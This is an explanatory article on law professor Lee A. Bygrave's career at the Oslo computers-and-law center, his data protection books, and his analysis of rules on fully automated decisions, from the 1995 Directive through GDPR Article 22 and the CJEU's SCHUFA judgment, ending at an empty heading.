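# Lee A. Bygrave's career and work in data protection and AI law

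## From Canberra to the Oslo center: education, posts and advisory work

Lee A. Bygrave is a professor of law at the University of Oslo who specialises in data protection law, which governs how organisations may collect, use and share information about identifiable people. He also calls the field data privacy law. He took two degrees in Canberra and a doctorate in Oslo, and made his career at the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (the Oslo center), a research unit of the university's law faculty.

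Bygrave's work matters to the regulation of AI because Europe had rules on automated decisions about people long before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, which sets duties according to a system's level of risk. EU data protection law has had a provision since 1995 on decisions that machines make without real human influence, and Bygrave published an early analysis of it. He has since written about people's ability to understand the systems around them, which he calls cognitive sovereignty, and about laws that require engineers to build legal rules into their products. The University of Oslo lists talks he gave in 2018 on how EU data privacy law would affect automated decisions, in 2021 on human oversight in the draft AI Act, and in 2024 on low-risk systems under the final Act.

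### Data protection law in outline

The law's reach depends on what counts as personal data. The EU Data Protection Directive of 1995 (the 1995 Directive) defined it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (quoted in Jon Bing, *Internationalisation and Constant Change*). A natural person is a human being, not a company, and the law calls that person the data subject. The word "identifiable" makes the definition broad, because a file with no name in it is still personal data if someone could work out who it describes, say from a customer number or from a birth date combined with a postcode.

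Lawyers disagree about what counts as personal data. Bing, who co-founded the Oslo center, describes a Norwegian case from 2002 about blood samples with research notes attached. The country's Data Protection Tribunal had to decide whether the blood itself was personal data. The majority thought it was not, because data are signs that people make and blood is a natural material. The minority compared the blood to a magnetic disk, which carries data even though nobody can read it without a machine. Bing thought that both arguments could work, and that the majority had really made a policy decision about how far the statute should reach. Denmark took the minority's view. Bygrave wrote a paper on this question in 2003, which the tribunal's website included among its case papers.

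Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything one can do with data, from collecting them to deleting them. When a bank assesses a loan application, the applicant is the data subject and the bank is the controller. A cloud company that stores the files on the bank's instructions is a "processor", which has fewer duties. The bank needs a legal ground to process the data, such as the applicant's consent or the needs of the contract. It must collect the data for a stated purpose, take no more than that purpose requires, keep them accurate and secure, and delete them when it no longer needs them. The applicant can ask for a copy and insist that the bank correct mistakes, and an independent public authority supervises compliance. If the bank also infers from the applicant's spending that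 a default is likely, and then raises the interest rate, it is profiling, which means inferring a person's characteristics from data and treating the person accordingly, as much commercial AI does.

An EU directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets each parliament write its own statute, so the 1995 Directive did not bind the bank directly, and a company active in ten countries faced ten versions of the rules. Norway is outside the EU but adopts such legislation through the European Economic Area Agreement, and its Data Protection Act of 2000 replaced a purely national act from 1978.

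The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 to replace the Directive, and it has applied since May 2018. A regulation applies directly in every member state, although the GDPR leaves a fair number of details to national law. The basic concepts are almost unchanged, but authorities can now fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Directive's Article 15, on fully automated decisions, became Article 22 of the GDPR in altered form. A new Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their technology and organisation from the start, a duty known as data protection by design.

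### Degrees and posts

Bygrave earned a Bachelor of Arts with honours in 1985 and a Bachelor of Laws with honours in 1989, both from the Australian National University, according to Singapore Management University's profile *Lee Andrew Bygrave*, written around 2019. He then moved to Oslo as a research fellow. By the mid-1990s he was publishing with colleagues there. *Reflections on the rationale for data protection laws* (Bygrave and Berg, 1995) takes up 37 pages of the anthology marking the Oslo center's twenty-fifth anniversary. His doctoral thesis also started from the question of what these laws are for.

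Oslo probably awarded Bygrave the degree of dr. juris in 2000, the date given in the Singapore profile. Schartum (2008), in *Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law*, dates Bygrave's thesis defense to 2001. Dag Wiese Schartum chaired the center at the time and has written books with Bygrave, so he was well placed to know. But he was summarizing forty years of history in a few pages, whereas the profile deals with Bygrave's degrees. The thesis came out as a book in 2002.

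In the meantime Bygrave had edited *Yulex 2001* (Bygrave, 2001), the first volume of a yearbook that the center sends out at Christmas. Its contents ranged from easy reading to heavily footnoted articles. He contributed an article on how privacy is affected when copyright holders enforce their rights by technical means.

He was an associate professor for a long time, until around 2015. Oxford University Press still gave him that title in its note on his 2014 book, though Schartum had loosely called him "professor" in 2008. The university calls him professor in its description of a research project that began in January 2016, and every later profile uses the same title. His profiles do not give the date he first became associate professor.

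Internet Policy Review's *Lee Andrew Bygrave* describes him as director of the Oslo center. He must have taken over after 2008, when Schartum held the post. Because the profile is undated, it does not show whether he is director today.

Alongside his Oslo chair, he has kept ties with four other universities. The Australian National University made him an honorary professor in its College of Law. At the University of New South Wales in Sydney, he was a founding co-director of the Cyberspace Law and Policy Centre and later a research associate there. At Oxford, he is an academic affiliate of HeLEX, a center for health, law and emerging technologies. Internet Policy Review also lists a senior research affiliation with the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University. He has also taught in Vienna, Stockholm, Tilburg, Tartu and Tel Aviv.

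### The Oslo center

Two Oslo professors, Knut S. Selmer and Jon Bing, began research on computers and law in 1970, which makes theirs the second-oldest academic group in the world devoted to the subject. According to Schartum, the group became a Section for Electronic Data Processing within the Department of Private Law in 1971 and has had its present English name since 1981. The Norwegian name has changed more often. In *Forord*, a preface to the center's fifty-year history, Dag Michalsen (2019), then dean of the law faculty, lists a "department for EDP questions", then an institute, and finally the present Senter for rettsinformatikk. He credits the group with practices that the rest of the faculty adopted later, including project-based research, outside funding and work across disciplines.

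Bing, who also wrote science fiction, was its central figure. His first big subject at the center was how a computer could find the right legal text. According to the University of Oslo's *Legal technology*, the group started this work in 1970, and one of its studies became the basis for Lovdata, the database where Norwegian lawyers now look up statutes and judgments. Bing's 1982 doctoral thesis set out a theory of how legal information travels. He succeeded Selmer as chair in 1989. Weitzenboeck, Mahler and Jones (2015), in *Introduction*, remember him for the contacts he made abroad and shared with younger colleagues, and for the "Monday Club", a monthly evening at his home for students and alumni. He died in January 2014.

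Two strands of the center's early work are closely related to Bygrave's later work. One concerned the use of computers in government. In 1977, while the center was studying the Norwegian housing benefit system, Bing published an article on "computer-friendly legislation", statutes drafted so that a machine can apply them. Schartum's 1993 thesis included a legal analysis of the program code that public agencies used to decide cases, two years before the EU legislated on automated decisions.

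The other strand was data protection. Selmer published *Data og personvern* ("Data and Privacy") with Ragnar Dag Blekeli in 1977, and members of the center took part in the expert committees' work on the Norwegian act of 1978. This work led to the "interest theory", which holds that the law should protect and weigh people's various interests in how others handle information about them. Schartum says that the theory shaped both the 1978 act and its successor of 2000. He also concedes that it "has remained a Norwegian specialty", with European principles mainly a supplement to it. Bygrave came to the subject from abroad and wrote for an international readership. Oxford University Press describes his 2014 book as using international instruments as the starting point for examining national law.

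The center is small for its reputation. Schartum and Bekken counted 28 researchers at the end of 2008 (*Yulex 2008*). Eleven of them belonged mainly to other parts of the law faculty, which left a core of seventeen in Domus Nova, a building in central Oslo. The center also had a library of about 10,000 volumes, which Schartum thought was one of the best in the world on computers and law.

The center also teaches a one-year master's program (LL.M.) in information and communication technology law, which is in English and draws students from every continent. Bygrave is one of the program's principal teachers, and he also runs the university's course on English contract law.

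### SIGNAL and VIROS

Bygrave has led two large research projects at the center, both with his colleague Tobias Mahler as second in charge. According to the University of Oxford's *Lee Bygrave*, he "currently heads" them, but that text dates from about 2019 and is no longer current.

The earlier project, Security in Internet Governance and Networks: Analysing the Law (SIGNAL), began on 1 January 2016. The University of Oslo's *About the Project* describes a five-year plan, although Science Norway called it a four-year project. The Research Council of Norway and UNINETT Norid AS, the company that runs the .no domain, funded the project, with some support from the university. The University of Miami's law school and Norway's National Security Authority were partners.

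The SIGNAL project studied how network security law was changing for the internet's critical infrastructure and cloud computing. The University of Oslo's *Research prongs* divides the work into encryption rules, cybercrime, the role of international organisations, and privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit how much personal data a system gives away. Three doctoral fellows were to do most of the research. One of them, Luca Tosoni, examined what criminal law can contribute to cybersecurity and whether the international instruments that require its use take sensible account of technical change. Bygrave himself took on privacy-enhancing technologies, including the question of whether legislators can give companies a reason to "hardwire" privacy into what they build.

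Vulnerability in the Robot Society (VIROS) studied robots moving from factories into homes and hospitals. Cristin's *Vulnerability in Robot Society (VIROS)*, a February 2021 entry in Norway's national research register, lists a project period of 1 October 2019 to 31 December 2023 and a total budget of 25.1 million kroner. The Research Council of Norway also funded this project, with a grant of 24 million kroner according to LawTransform's *New project*. The University of Oslo's *Projects*, an undated list of the center's current work, includes VIROS but not SIGNAL.

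The project brought together lawyers, social scientists and a robotics group from the university's Department of Informatics, and it planned to involve two Norwegian robot makers and one Japanese. The University of Oslo's *About the project* states the hypotheses the team meant to test. Factory robots work in controlled spaces, often away from people, so the team supposed that moving robots into close contact with humans would force designers and regulators to rethink safety, security and privacy together. It also supposed that soft law (standards, guidelines and other non-binding rules) suits such a fast-changing field, provided that legislation sets some basic requirements. The team expected that careful choice of hardware and software would remove a substantial part of the danger before any lawyer became involved.

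The team concluded early on that the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which governs the safety of equipment used in health care, did not protect patients well enough against some risks from care robots, especially risks to mental health. It recommended that the EU revise the regulation. The point is sound, though limited, because safety engineers have long experience with machines that crush or burn people and much less with machines whose companionship harms patients.

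### Advisory work

According to his profiles, Bygrave has also advised governments and international bodies. The Oxford and Singapore profiles list the European Commission, the Nordic Council of Ministers (through which the Nordic governments cooperate), the Norwegian government, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. Oxford University Press also lists the Constitution Committee of the British House of Lords.

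All five roles are known only from these profiles, which don't include when he advised, what each body asked him to do or what he delivered. The Oxford and Singapore versions share nearly all their wording, so they count as one source. There is no particular reason to doubt the claims, since bodies like these regularly consult academics, often in a meeting or a short memorandum that nobody publishes. But the profiles cannot show that he influenced any particular law or policy.

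His documented practical advice covers narrower subjects. Examples are the 2003 paper on biological material and a 2024 report, written with Christiane Hunsbedt, Annette Fagerlund and Solveig Langsrud, on the genome sequencing of *Listeria*, a bacterium that contaminates food. Sequencing can help trace an infection to its source, which makes the data valuable to inspectors and awkward for the producer that holds them. The report covers what role such data should play in judging food safety, when the authorities may demand sequences or bacterial samples from a company, and whether a company may obtain those that the authorities hold. It deals mainly with Norway and uses Austrian experience for comparison. Bygrave and his colleagues also asked the people affected by the rules what they wanted from the technology and what obstacles they faced.

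## Main books and co-authors

Bygrave's first book grew out of an honours thesis he wrote in Canberra about Australia's then-new Privacy Act of 1988. He felt he had only touched on the subject, and he spent much of the 1990s on a doctorate about it in Oslo, with Knut Selmer as assistant supervisor. The doctoral thesis appeared in Oslo in 1999, and Kluwer published a book closely based on it, *Data Protection Law*, three years later. In the preface, Bygrave (2002) dates his doctorate to May 2000, which settles a small disagreement between his Singapore profile and Schartum.

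### What the law is for, how it works and where it fails

The subtitle, *Approaching Its Rationale, Logic and Limits*, names three topics. By "rationale" Bygrave means the origins and purposes of data protection law, and by "logic" he means its basic rules and the mechanisms for enforcing them. "Limits" covers both where this law differs from other kinds of law and where its rules demonstrably don't work.

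Bygrave thought that lawyers repeated the usual view that the purpose of data protection law is to protect privacy without checking it against the statutes, many of which contained no statement of purpose. Privacy does not explain all of their content. For example, a rule that requires a bank to keep accurate records may not reduce what the bank knows about its customers.

He therefore built on the Norwegian interest theory and listed more than twenty interests that the statutes protect or could protect, divided into two groups. One group concerns the quality of information and of the systems that process it. Data should be valid, meaning they match the facts about the person, and information should be useful, meaning relevant and complete for the purpose at hand. A correct record of someone's religion is valid but irrelevant to a loan application. The systems should also be reliable and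 comprehensible, including to the people whose data they hold. Comprehensibility is close to what Bygrave later calls cognitive sovereignty.

The other group concerns the position of individuals and the quality of society. It consists of privacy, autonomy, civility, pluralism, democracy, the rule of law and "balanced control", which Bygrave took from Schartum. Balanced control means, for instance, that a welfare agency should try to find people who claim too little as well as catch those who claim too much.

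These interests can conflict. In the early 1990s, mobile phone companies asked Norway's Data Inspectorate for permission to file customers under their national identity numbers. The numbers would have prevented mix-ups and reduced fraud, but they also make it easier to link registers. The Inspectorate refused. On appeal, the Ministry of Justice agreed that the numbers would improve the data, but upheld the refusal because many people would feel the practice violated their integrity.

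Bygrave's list could not have decided this case because it does not rank the interests. He and Berg had criticised the older Norwegian list for the same omission in 1995, but by 2002 he thought the weight of each interest depended too much on the circumstances for a general ranking. He was probably right, so the list serves as a checklist, and the authority handling the case still has to make the hard choice between interests.

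On the law's logic, Bygrave finds broadly the same core principles in every country. Most are duties that the bank in the earlier loan example has to meet, such as collecting data fairly and for a stated purpose. He thinks one could add the principle that a machine's assessment of someone's character should not be the sole basis for a decision. Legislators worded the principles loosely, using terms such as "fair" and "relevant", and often left a data protection authority to develop more detailed rules.

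He used profiling to find the limits of data protection law. An insurer may build a profile from statistics about large groups, and the law mostly doesn't cover data that nobody can link to an individual. It therefore applies only once the insurer uses the profile on a customer, after any mistake in the profile has been made. The principle that organisations should collect as little data as possible can make this worse, because an insurer that knows very little about each customer may fall back on a cruder profile and misjudge more people.

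Bygrave suggested that organisations should have to weigh the costs and benefits before using a profile that could significantly affect someone. He doubted that they would restrain themselves, since broadly similar rules on data matching in the United States and Australia had evidently had little effect. Licensing by the data protection authority, which Norway had practised under its 1978 act, might work better despite the bureaucracy. The EU's GDPR later came closer to the self-assessment he distrusted, as controllers assess high-risk processing themselves and must consult the authority beforehand only if they cannot reduce the risk.

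### Companies and households

Bygrave's most controversial claim in the book is that organisations and groups share many of these interests and should have at least some of the same rights. Austria, Denmark, Norway and Luxembourg had already passed laws in the late 1970s that covered information about companies. French legislators considered one too, but gave up after business groups objected. Most of the opposition evidently came from IBM, which feared that its competitors would use the right of access to see what it had stored.

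Supporters of such laws pointed to small firms. Suppose two people run identical shops and only one has incorporated. If the law covers only human beings, the owner who trades in her own name can demand to see and correct a credit agency's file on the shop, but the other owner cannot do so on behalf of her company.

Bygrave rejects both premises of the usual argument for excluding companies from data protection law, which were that the law is about privacy and that only human beings can have privacy. His list shows that the law protects more than privacy, and a company has an obvious interest in the accuracy of its credit file. Against the second premise, he draws on Alan Westin, an American scholar who defined privacy as a claim to control information about oneself and applied the idea to organisations as well as individuals. Westin argued that a business or political party cannot act independently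 if outsiders can see all its plans.

Critics of this view say that privacy exists to protect feelings, which companies do not have. Several judges of the High Court of Australia took this position in 2001. Bygrave answers by comparing privacy with defamation law, which also began as a protection for individuals. Many countries now let companies sue for defamation, because a damaged reputation harms them in other ways. In 1987 Norway's Supreme Court awarded an engineering company compensation for non-economic harm after a newspaper published defamatory claims about its oil rigs. The comparison shows that a legal right can grow beyond its original purpose, although legislators still need a reason to extend it.

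The case for protecting a small family company is easy to make, because information about the firm's debts is in practice information about the family. General Motors and IBM, by contrast, have goals and ways of working that do not belong to any particular employee or shareholder. Companies like these can also look after themselves, and the public has good reason to want to know what they are doing. Bygrave replies that such large companies are rare. In 1970, just under 60 percent of American corporations had assets below $100,000, and over 90 percent had ten shareholders or fewer. This is a good argument for protecting small firms, but not for protecting companies like General Motors.

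For large companies, Bygrave has to argue from consequences. He argues that giving more parties a right to see their files makes data processing more open in general, and that exceptions can deal with information the public ought to have. Norway and Denmark had already tried this, with modest benefits to companies and few apparent drawbacks, though he admits that the evidence is thin.

A household is made up of people who can be harmed, but it has no board to act for it. A lender might treat everyone at an address as a bad risk because one person there failed to pay. Finland's act of 1999 expressly covers information about a person's family or household, but it is hard to see how a household could exercise rights of its own, because its members may disagree about whether a record is accurate or whether to consent to its use. Bygrave suggests that an outsider could judge whether the record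 is accurate. The data protection authority could set conditions for using the data, so that the household's consent would not be needed.

A Norwegian government committee had seen no need for rules on groups, partly because people would rarely experience group data as "very personal". Bygrave points out that the US Army used aggregate census data in the Second World War to help locate and intern people of Japanese descent. But he accepts that strict rules on group data could interfere with freedom of expression, because people must have some room to voice even foolish opinions about groups.

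Another objection is that dignity belongs to individuals, and Bygrave's own list makes this harder to answer. He writes that privacy, autonomy and the other interests in the second group all rest ultimately on a concern for human dignity. A company has no dignity, though it can matter to people who do. Bygrave also argues, as Westin does, that independent organisations help keep power dispersed in a democracy. But that argument makes the company's rights only a means to people's ends, and a legislature could withdraw them once they stopped serving those ends. Bart van der Sloot's *Do privacy and data protection rules apply to legal persons* (2015) begins with much the same objection, but he concludes that extending the rules to legal persons is fairly unproblematic and proposes a two-tiered system.

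Lawmakers have mostly excluded organisations from general data protection law. In *Data Protection Law* (2003), a review of the book, Oppenheim wrote that there was "absolutely no push" to cover organisations and called the discussion "entirely theoretical". He overlooked the EU's telecommunications rules, which already gave companies some protection, but he has been proved right about general data protection law. Norway and Iceland had dropped companies from their general acts in 2000, the GDPR protects only natural persons, and Switzerland removed companies from its act with effect from 2023. Scholars have continued to discuss protection for groups, and *Group Privacy* (2017) has chapters on genetic groups and on the mass interception of communications.

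### Comparing legal systems

Oppenheim admired the research and recommended the book to scholars, though he thought it of little interest to practitioners. One of his complaints was that it contained surprisingly little on how people's rights differ between countries. This was partly deliberate, as Bygrave used foreign law mainly to illustrate problems and possible solutions. He declined to rank national systems at any length because so much depends on informal traditions that an outsider can easily misread.

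Bygrave published comparative surveys in 2004 and 2010, followed by a book, *Data Privacy Law: An International Perspective* (2014). By then more than 70 countries had data privacy laws. The book moves from international agreements to national law and covers topics ranging from the definition of personal data to enforcement. It also considers how data privacy law interacts with other fields, including employment, consumer, intellectual property and competition law. Oxford University Press advertises it as the first book to examine the law's fundamental aims and principles, together with its enforcement, in an international context. This slightly overstates the book's novelty, since his 2002 book had already covered much of the same ground on aims and principles.

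In his later work, Bygrave examines why countries outside Europe adopt European rules. The standard answer is the "Brussels effect", a term Columbia law professor Anu Bradford coined in 2012. According to the European Liberal Forum's *The Brussels Effect Digitalisation and the Future of Transatlantic Relations* (2022), international companies tend to follow the GDPR worldwide. Governments follow it too. Boshe and Goberna Caride, in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*, give the example of Mauritius, which amended its data protection act in 2018 partly to comply with the GDPR. Nigeria's rules give the GDPR and its case law persuasive effect on matters the Nigerian provisions don't cover.

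In *The ‘Strasbourg Effect’ on data protection in light of the ‘Brussels Effect’*, Bygrave (2021) considers a second source of influence, the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. The Council is separate from the EU and larger, and countries outside Europe can join its 1981 convention on data protection. Its members agreed on a modernised version, Convention 108+, in 2018. Because the Council has no single market to pressure other countries with, Bygrave expects the convention's influence outside Europe to depend mainly on the appeal of its ideas and on acculturation, in which states gradually adopt the norms of those they deal with.

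He thinks it will depend to a lesser degree on whether the EU uses its influence to get countries to join. The EU can readily do so because it allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. Under the GDPR's preamble, the European Commission should take membership of the convention into account when judging adequacy.

The two effects are hard to separate in practice. Mauritius had joined the convention in 2016, so both the Council of Europe and the EU could claim some credit for its new act. The EU's influence may also be weakening. ECDPM, a think tank on development policy, reports that India, Brazil and Japan are developing their own digital rules, while critics inside the EU see its recent "digital omnibus" of simplifications as a retreat from digital rights. If the EU loses some of its influence, the convention will depend even more on persuasion.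 Some scholars would welcome that. *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR* argues that European values will spread more sustainably through cooperation than through the Brussels effect.

### The GDPR commentary

Bygrave's largest joint work is *The EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR): A Commentary*, which Oxford University Press published in 2020. He edited it with Christopher Kuner, a law professor in Brussels, and Christopher Docksey, a former director at the EU's own data protection authority. Laura Drechsler was assistant editor. For each of the GDPR's 99 articles, the contributors explain where the wording came from and how courts and authorities have read it. The commentary is much more useful to practitioners than the 2002 book, because a lawyer with a question about one provision can go straight to the entry on it.

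Bygrave wrote the entries on Article 22, about fully automated decisions, and Article 25, about data protection by design. He and Luca Tosoni, who was a doctoral fellow on the SIGNAL project, wrote several of the entries on definitions, including those on "controller", "consent" and "personal data".

Bygrave had long worked on the definition of personal data. In the foreword to the 2002 book, the Australian judge Michael Kirby singled out its treatment of the term as one of the most detailed in English. Kirby knew the subject, having chaired the group that drafted the OECD's privacy guidelines, though a foreword is not an independent review. It was then unclear whether a computer's internet address was personal data. Bygrave suggested widening the definition to include data that allow someone to contact a person, even without knowing who that person is.

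The EU kept identifiability as the test, and its Court of Justice interpreted it broadly. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that a visitor's dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (September 2025), it held that data in which codes replace names are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. New case law quickly dates any commentary, and the editors and Tosoni had already published an update covering selected articles in 2021.

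### Work with Schartum

Bygrave's longest partnership has been with Dag Wiese Schartum, and much of what they wrote together is in Norwegian. Their textbook *Personvern i informasjonssamfunnet* ("Data Protection in the Information Society") came out in 2004, with a second edition in 2011. In 2006 they completed a review of the Personal Data Act of 2000 for two government ministries and set out where the Act needed to change.

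In *Consent, Proportionality and Collective Power* (2009), Bygrave and Schartum addressed a weakness in the idea that people can protect themselves by refusing consent. A customer who dislikes a company's terms usually cannot bargain over them. They suggested that organisations could decide on consent for many people at once, much as a trade union negotiates for its members. This partly solves the problem of group consent that Bygrave had left to the authorities in 2002, though a member who disagrees with the organisation is still bound by its decision.

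The two also co-edited *Jon Bing: En hyllest / A Tribute* (2014), a memorial collection. Bygrave had earlier edited *Internet Governance: Infrastructure and Institutions* (2009) with Bing.

### Contracts and the meaning of "information"

*Internet Governance by Contract* (2015) continues the subject of the book with Bing. Bygrave examines how private agreements regulate matters on the internet that people would normally expect legislation to regulate. For example, anyone who registers a .com address has to accept a set procedure for disputes with trademark owners, and can lose the address under it. The seller includes this term because its own contract with ICANN requires it. The rule applies to customers worldwide, although no parliament passed it. In theory they have agreed to it, but they cannot negotiate a different term if they want a .com address.

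In the same year, Bygrave published *Information Concepts in Law* in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*. He criticises lawmakers for using "information" and "data" carelessly, often without defining them. Norway and Denmark reached opposite answers in the dispute over blood samples under laws that implemented the same directive, which shows why the definitions matter.

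## The right not to be judged by a machine alone

In 1978 France passed a data protection act that limited the use of computers to judge people. When a court decision involved appraising someone's conduct, the judge could not base it on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government agencies and companies could use such processing, but not as the only basis for such decisions. People also gained a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results used against them. Portugal and Spain adopted similar rules in the early 1990s, and the EU included a version in Article 15 of the 1995 Directive.

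In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) found two fears in the European Commission's comments on its drafts of the Directive. In 1990 the Commission worried that powerful institutions would make decisions about people based on their "data shadow", the picture of them in the files, and that people would lose any influence over the outcome. In 1992 it added that results from sophisticated software look objective, so officials may give them too much weight and stop taking responsibility.

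Bygrave also saw a concern for human dignity behind these comments. He and Berg had written in 1995 that people's interest in non-automated decisions was not based only on the risk that machines make mistakes. Someone who objects to being judged by a machine at all would still object even if better software removed that risk.

### Four conditions

Article 15 applied only if four conditions were met: a decision was made, it had legal or otherwise significant effects on the person, it was based solely on automated processing, and the processing was intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of the person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

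Bygrave read "decision" broadly, so that an organisation could not escape the rule by calling its decision a plan or advice if it was likely to act on it. He thought software could make a decision with no human present, for example when a website changes its advertisements to suit a visitor's browsing history. He answered the objection that deciding is a mental act by arguing that the software's logic is similar enough to human reasoning for this purpose, and that the person responsible for programming it could count as the decision-maker anyway.

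Bygrave took the word "solely" to mean that nobody actively exercises real influence on the outcome. A decision is therefore still fully automated if an official signs whatever the computer produces. Taken literally, the word would make the rule useless, because people write the programs that make the decisions.

Suppose a cash machine refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty. No human takes part, and the refusal may matter a great deal to the customer. But the machine has only checked a balance, not evaluated the customer's character, so the fourth condition is not met. It would be met if the bank's computer had refused after analysing the customer's payment history, because it would then be assessing creditworthiness.

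A pension decision based only on income and assets is harder to classify. A Norwegian government committee thought it fell outside the rule. Bygrave saw solid grounds for including it, since linking the figures creates a rudimentary profile.

In one of Bygrave's examples, an online loan service's program offers a customer a loan on terms she likes, but ignores facts about her life that would have qualified her for a larger loan on better terms. She doesn't feel harmed. Bygrave argued that her reaction could not settle whether the decision affected her significantly, so Article 15 might still cover it. However, the article made an exception for contracts when the person's request had been granted. The customer could therefore lose her protection because she got a loan, even though it was a poor one.

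The same problem arises with psychometric tests, which employers use to measure applicants' personality or abilities. If a computer rejects every applicant on test scores alone, Article 15 can apply even though nobody's situation has changed. If it instead gives an applicant the job, the exception removes her right to object, even if she found the test demeaning or it failed to show that she was qualified for a better post.

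### A house of cards

Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it collapsed if any one of its conditions was not met. In 2000 a condition could easily go unmet, since fully automated decisions of this kind still seemed far from widespread.

Even when someone used the right, the controller only had to review the criteria behind the decision critically, and could then keep them. Article 15 may have been more useful combined with people's right to know the logic of such decisions. Bygrave reasoned that controllers would have to understand their systems to explain that logic. They would also have to document at least which categories of data they used and what role each one played.

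He nevertheless wanted most, if not all, future data protection laws worldwide to include the underlying principle. He thought it was sound even though the provision was poorly drafted, and he expected automated profiling to spread. In his 2002 book, he also suggested adding it to the core principles of data protection law.

At the time, the principle had poor prospects outside Europe. The "safe harbor" agreement of 2000, which set conditions for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, left it out. Bygrave concluded that the EU would probably not demand it of other countries. Bills then before the Canadian and Australian parliaments did not include it. Even the EU's data protection authorities did not count it among the basic principles when they judged foreign laws. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+ has since included a similar restriction, which could extend the principle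 to countries outside Europe.

### What Article 22 changed

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face fully automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It mentions profiling but drops the old condition about evaluating personal aspects. In *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017), Mendoza and Bygrave argued that the new provision was stronger on its face but doubted it would have much practical impact on profiling.

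At that stage, Bygrave and Mendoza thought Article 22 covered only decisions that involved profiling. Bygrave had changed his mind by the time he wrote the Article 22 entry for the 2020 GDPR commentary, where he treated profiling as just one kind of automated processing that the article covers. In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* (2022), he lists his own chapter with Mendoza among the works that limit the article to profiling.

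His later reading covers more decisions. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection authorities, give the example of a speeding fine based purely on a camera's evidence, an automated decision that need not involve profiling. A cash machine's refusal is also harder to exclude now. It would have to be too minor to count, or the bank would have to rely on an exception.

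There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision entirely to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

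These safeguards now apply whether or not the person's request was refused. The customer with the poor loan offer and the applicant whom a computer hired for the wrong job can both ask for a human to review the decision. Bygrave considers the right to demand proper human review the article's most valuable achievement.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, philosophical beliefs or sexual orientation. A fully automated decision can use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards.

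### The human who merely approves

A lender could try to get around Article 22 by paying an employee to click "approve" on every result the computer produces. The Article 29 Working Party rejected this, much as Bygrave had in 2000. It wanted the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

Even a sincere human reviewer may not be an adequate check on the machine. Bygrave points to research on "automation bias", which found that people miss events the computer fails to flag, and follow its recommendations even when these contradict their training. Some scholars infer that many decisions made with AI support are in substance fully automated.

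The few courts that had considered the question by 2022 had mostly found the opposite. Bygrave lists a German case from 2014 about credit scores, a Dutch case about a questionnaire that assessed the psychological condition of gun licence applicants, and an Austrian case about software that estimated jobseekers' prospects.

SCHUFA, the company in the German case, was later involved in another dispute, which reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

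The CJEU held in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The CJEU wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, the credit agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

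The judgment supports Bygrave's broad reading of "decision" and goes beyond it. In 2000 he wrote that a decision must have some binding effect on whoever made it, but a credit agency doesn't lend money, so its score doesn't commit it to any action. The CJEU instead looked at how the bank used the score. An agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just because an employee at the bank signs the refusal. The court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score in less clear cases.

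The court also listed only three conditions for Article 22, leaving out the old one about personal aspects. This fits Bygrave's later view that Article 22 doesn't require profiling, but the court didn't need to settle the point because SCHUFA's scoring was clearly profiling.

### A right or a ban

The 1995 Directive required member states to give people a right to object to fully automated decisions, but allowed states to go further. Norway gave its citizens that right, while Belgium banned such decisions, with exceptions. The GDPR applies directly, so Article 22 has to mean the same everywhere. If it is a right that people must invoke, a bank can automate every loan decision until a customer objects. If it is a ban, the bank needs one of the three exceptions before it starts.

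Bygrave argued in 2022 that people have to invoke the right in Article 22, citing a 2021 article by Luca Tosoni, his co-author on the commentary. Both relied on the article's wording, which gives the data subject a "right", on its legislative history, and on other provisions of the GDPR. A separate EU directive on police and criminal justice data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, expressly prohibits solely automated decisions, which suggests that legislators could have written a ban into Article 22 if they had wanted one. Bygrave was interpreting the law as it stood, and accepted that a ban would make Article 22 more powerful.

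The Article 29 Working Party had reached the opposite conclusion. It relied on the GDPR's preamble, which says that fully automated decisions "should be allowed" in the cases covered by the exceptions. This implies that they are otherwise forbidden. It also argued that a ban protects people without their having to act and fits the GDPR's aim of giving them control over their data.

The argument from the preamble is fairly weak, as preambles are not binding and the same passage also refers to a right. The point about automatic protection is stronger, because someone who doesn't know that a computer rejected her application cannot object to the decision.

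The CJEU sided with the authorities in *SCHUFA*. It called Article 22 a "prohibition in principle" and held that individuals do not need to invoke it. The court relied on the advice of its Advocate General and read the exceptions together with the preamble. Tosoni and Bygrave's reading is no longer a reliable guide to the law, although the court did not discuss the legislative history, which was part of their argument.

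This meant SCHUFA needed an exception even if nobody objected. The German court had serious doubts about whether the relevant German statute provided one, and the CJEU left that question to the German court.

### Could a machine be fairer?

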